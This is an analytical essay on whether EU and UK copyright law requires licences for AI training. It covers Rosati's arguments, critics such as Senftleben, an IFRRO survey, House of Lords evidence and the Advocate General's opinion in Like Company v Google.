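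The comparison with platforms is fairly strong. YouTube hosts what other people upload, whereas an AI provider supplies the software that makes the copy. A reader of The IPKat preferred to compare AI with a camera, since people can film in a cinema without making the manufacturer an infringer. But a camera doesn't already contain parts of the film, whereas an AI model can memorise parts of a work. The provider may not know what its model has memorised, so it may be harder to show that it acted deliberately.

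Rosati would reserve exceptions such as quotation for users, because only they enter into a "dialogue" with an earlier work. A music historian who generates a song in the style of Oasis to discuss the band's technique in a thesis might be able to rely on quotation, but a nightclub owner who generates one to play commercially probably couldn't. She adds that even the historian might lose the defence if the developer had unlawfully trained the AI on Oasis's songs. This seems to go too far, because the quotation rule requires the quoted work to have lawfully reached the public, and Oasis's records have.

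### Why she ends up at licensing

In *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, Rosati (2025) concluded that developers could not train models without licences by treating training as research or as learning.

She starts from the premise that training involves copying in the legal sense. Some scholars reply that a model only picks up patterns and doesn't use an author's expression. Rosati answers that the reproduction right covers copies in any form, whatever their purpose, and that Japan, Singapore, Britain and the EU probably wouldn't have passed exceptions for mining if nobody needed them. Legislators sometimes pass an exception just to remove doubt, but Article 4 supports her because it refers to "reproductions" made for mining.

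Rosati then argues that mining is only one part of training. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under Article 4. She takes this to mean that mining is relevant to training, but not that the two are the same. A developer therefore needs a licence or another exception for whatever else it copies, and she finds no exception that fits:

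- **Scientific research (Article 3).** Scraping websites and compiling a dataset do not in themselves produce new knowledge, and she doubts that such indiscriminate collecting follows scientific methods. A university may work with a company, but the university must do the mining.
- **Non-commercial research.** The InfoSoc Directive lets Member States allow this, but Rosati would exclude any project with even a potential commercial purpose.
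- **Teaching.** This exception is for people who teach, and only for illustrating what they teach.

The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, pointed out that people read the news and then sell what they know without paying the newspaper again. Rosati replied that a machine, unlike a person, has to copy the text to "learn" from it. A person who reproduced protected parts of an article would also need permission or an exception.

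Two further conditions apply to every exception. One is lawful access, which Rosati interprets to mean that the rightholder or the law must have authorised a file's publication, so free availability online isn't enough. She relies on a 2014 ruling in which the Court of Justice refused to let people make private copies from pirated sources, even though the private copying exception did not mention the source. Christophe Geiger and Bernd Justin Jütte disagree that lawful access is a general requirement.

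The other is the three-step test. Rosati takes the steps in order and argues that an exception for all AI training would fail each one:

1. It would not be limited to a special case, because it would let developers use millions of works for almost any product.
2. It would conflict with normal exploitation. She counts potential markets as well as existing ones, so an exception can fail if it threatens sales of training licences. It can also fail if the model's songs compete with the songs used to train it.
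3. It would unreasonably harm rightholders, who would lose control of their works as well as income.

In a 2025 IPKat post, Rosati distinguished an AI tool that helps doctors with diagnoses from an AI service whose songs compete with human ones. This makes her position more moderate than the word "licensing" suggests, though she doesn't say exactly how to separate the two kinds of AI.

The argument is weakest where it relies on the potential market for licences. Developers buy training licences partly because they fear the law requires them. If a court then treats those sales as proof that the law must require licences, the reasoning is circular. Her point about competing songs doesn't have this problem.

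Rosati also doubts that American fair use would cover most commercial training. She cites *Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence*, in which a developer lost after using a legal publisher's summaries to build a competing search tool. She also relies on the judge in *Kadrey v Meta*, who wrote that training without permission would be illegal in most cases. But Meta won because the authors suing it made the wrong argument and did not produce the right evidence.

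Rosati thinks a company cannot avoid the problem by training its models abroad if it wants to offer them in the EU, because the AI Act requires compliance with EU copyright rules wherever the training took place. Mattias Rättzén and Katharina de la Durantaye argue that the provision does not have this effect. Rosati was more cautious before a House of Lords committee in November 2025, when she called the effect "alleged" and said it was too soon to tell.

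The record industry's federation, IFPI, requested both studies. Rosati discloses this at the end of each and takes sole responsibility for the views and any errors. An anonymous reviewer read each one for the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*. IFPI's request may have influenced which questions she asked, and it may explain why so many of her examples come from music, but it doesn't make the legal reasoning wrong.

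### The case for a wider exception

Before the first LAION judgment, Andrés Guadamuz suggested that creating the dataset might not lead to liability. Both Hamburg courts then ruled for LAION, and the appeal judges took a much broader view of research than Rosati does.

Martin Senftleben has disagreed with her more directly. He and several co-authors proposed a "European Research Freedom Act" to reform the EU's research exceptions. Rosati's 2025 study was partly a response to such calls.

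In October 2025 Senftleben argued that the mining exceptions could apply to training generative AI, and that courts should not use the three-step test as a "backdoor" to make them inapplicable. Rosati replied twelve days later in her IPKat post. She said that the test was a basic condition of every exception rather than an extra hurdle, and that the mining exceptions also did not cover all of AI development.

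She is right that the test applies, but Senftleben has a good point about Article 4. Its opt-out already protects the market for licences. If the exception also fails wherever somebody could sell a licence, the opt-out has little purpose.

The scholars Tim Dornis and Nicola Lucchi would limit the exceptions more than Rosati does. They argue that the EU did not write the exceptions with AI training in mind, whereas Rosati accepts that the exceptions can cover some of the copying.

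In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out on economic grounds, arguing that countries with restrictive rules may lose the chance to develop models that understand their own languages and cultures. He adds that creators would still have copyright in what a model reproduces, so training is not the only stage at which the law can protect them. Rosati agrees that copyright applies to outputs. This protection does not help, however, an illustrator whose clients switch to AI pictures that copy no particular work. Meta funded Biga's brief, so both sides of this debate include work funded by an interested party.

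### Control or payment?

In her reply to Senftleben, Rosati rejects the idea of a law that would let AI developers train on everything but make them pay. She argues that copyright allows its holder to refuse, and that a rightholder who can't refuse may not be able to negotiate a decent price.

Two months later, a study for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee reached a different conclusion (European Parliament, 2025). It compared the economic effects of an exception, an exception with an opt-out, a licensing market and statutory licensing, in which the law grants permission and requires payment. It found statutory licensing the best, according to Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework*. The study focused mainly on total welfare and on maintaining the supply of good creative work. Rosati gives more weight to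 the author's right to refuse permission, so better economic data alone would not settle the disagreement.

Licensing also may not pay the people who made the work, because licence fees go to whoever holds the rights, often a publisher or a record company. Rijo (2026) describes research on this problem in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. Rosati usually writes about "authors and rightholders" together, and in arguing for licensing she says little about how they should divide the money.

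### Evidence to the House of Lords

On 25 November 2025 Rosati gave evidence to the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee alongside Alina Trapova, a lecturer at University College London. A member asked whether AI meant that British copyright law needed updating. Trapova said it did, while Rosati said the law didn't need updating for text and data mining but did for image rights, if Parliament wanted to treat them as intellectual property.

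The Communications and Digital Committee's *AI and copyright* (2025) records their reasons. Rosati said no court had yet tested Britain's 2014 exception for non-commercial research, and she wanted evidence of a problem before Parliament changed it. Trapova also wanted evidence but preferred legislation to waiting for the courts, because litigation is expensive and leaves everyone uncertain.

They agreed that Britain should deal with deepfakes, since English law has no image right as such. But Trapova wanted a separate law. She thought proposals in Denmark and the Netherlands risked treating a person's likeness as one more thing to license.

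They differed more on transparency. Under the EU's template for describing training data, developers provide a summary that includes the top domain names they scraped. Rosati feared this "might not do the trick". A dataset may look lawful but contain material that somebody else scraped without permission, which a list of big websites would not reveal. Trapova thought it would be too burdensome to list every web address, partly because copyright needs no registration and a developer can't easily tell what it protects. Both have a point, but an author who wants to prove that a company copied a particular book needs more than a list of domains.

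Trapova was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Rosati also supported the code, but said that "a voluntary obligation is no obligation".

Rosati told the committee that licensing seemed to be growing quickly around the world. Trapova said it was too soon to credit the EU's opt-out for the deals, because the contracts were secret and companies might be signing them to avoid lawsuits elsewhere. She also worried that artists could not see how much of the money reached them.

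In April 2026 a guide that Rosati wrote with the International Federation of Reproduction Rights Organisations (IFRRO) still described a British reform as under consideration.

### What nine out of ten respondents said

IFRRO's members license the copying of books, newspapers and pictures, so they would gain if AI developers had to buy licences. IFRRO's *AI Governance Guide* (2026) describes the organisation's collaboration with Rosati as "longstanding". It follows her view that no exception covers all of training, and adds that copyright may protect a sufficiently distinctive and personal style. Courts usually treat style as an idea that anyone may use rather than as protected expression, a distinction Rosati studied at Cambridge, so this would considerably extend copyright.

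In October 2026, IFRRO published a further study with her on the harm that generative AI does to rightholders. It combines legal analysis with a survey that drew nearly 2,000 responses. Many respondents were probably individual authors, artists or publishers, since IFRRO has only a little over 160 members, although Stockholm University describes it as a survey of IFRRO's member organisations.

Albanese (2026) reports in *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues* that more than 90% of survey respondents agreed that generative AI had "directly and negatively impacted" rightholders' earnings. 96% thought current copyright law did not protect them adequately, and more than half believed licences for AI would greatly improve their finances.

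The "nine out of ten" figure therefore measures how many people agreed with a statement, not how many authors have lost income or how much they lost. People who had lost work may also have been more likely to answer.

The figure also doesn't separate the effects of unlicensed training from those of AI in general. A translator might lose work even to a model trained only on licensed material. Under the three-step test, a court would need to know what harm the exception itself had caused.

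### The opinion in *Like Company*

The Court of Justice received its first case on generative AI from Hungary. The claimant, Like Company, runs several websites there. It says that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot, and that Gemini reproduced them in its answers. Like Company relies on press publishers' related right, which covers online uses of their publications.

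A Hungarian court asked the Court four questions. Two were about whether training involves the reproduction right and, if so, whether the mining exception applies. The other two were about the chatbot's answers. The IFRRO guide had urged the Court to find that training does involve the reproduction right and to keep the exception "specific and limited".

In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the training questions in this case, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and he did not consider training an "online use" of a press publication.

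In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) discusses training anyway, to help the Court, but warns that some of his views on it are provisional. He agrees with Rosati that training involves reproduction, but appears to disagree with her about the exception. One of his headings reads "The three-step test does not call for a different interpretation". The test can only narrow an exception, so the heading implies that he thinks the mining exception covers at least some training and that the test does not remove that coverage. If the Court eventually agreed, Rosati would lose one of her main reasons for requiring licences, though her arguments about lawful access and about copying outside mining would remain.

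The opinion is closer to her work on outputs. Gemini can search the web for current articles and use them to write an answer. Szpunar advised that this may infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances. Rijo (2026) describes two in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*: when the answer lets readers skip the article, and when the system gets past a paywall. Facts remain free for anyone to use. Szpunar also considered whether the chatbot's provider is the one using the articles, much as Rosati had asked who was responsible for an infringing picture or song.

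He cited her study on outputs, her 2021 commentary and her 2018 briefing. Stockholm University says the three works provide context on the EU's legal framework and on the relationship between copyright and AI. That doesn't mean he adopted her conclusions. The university's list doesn't include the 2025 study, where she makes her fullest case for licensing.

Rosati said that he had dealt with several of the most important issues in AI and copyright. She noted that he thought the Court should leave the training questions unanswered in this case, and that he warned against drawing overly broad conclusions from the opinion. She did not say whether she agreed with him about the training questions.

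In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticises the economics in Szpunar's opinion. He counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with Google, but no competition authority has found that they can. This is a problem for Rosati too, because a right to refuse is less useful to a small publisher that can't risk disappearing from Google.

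The Court of Justice had not ruled by 10 November 2026.
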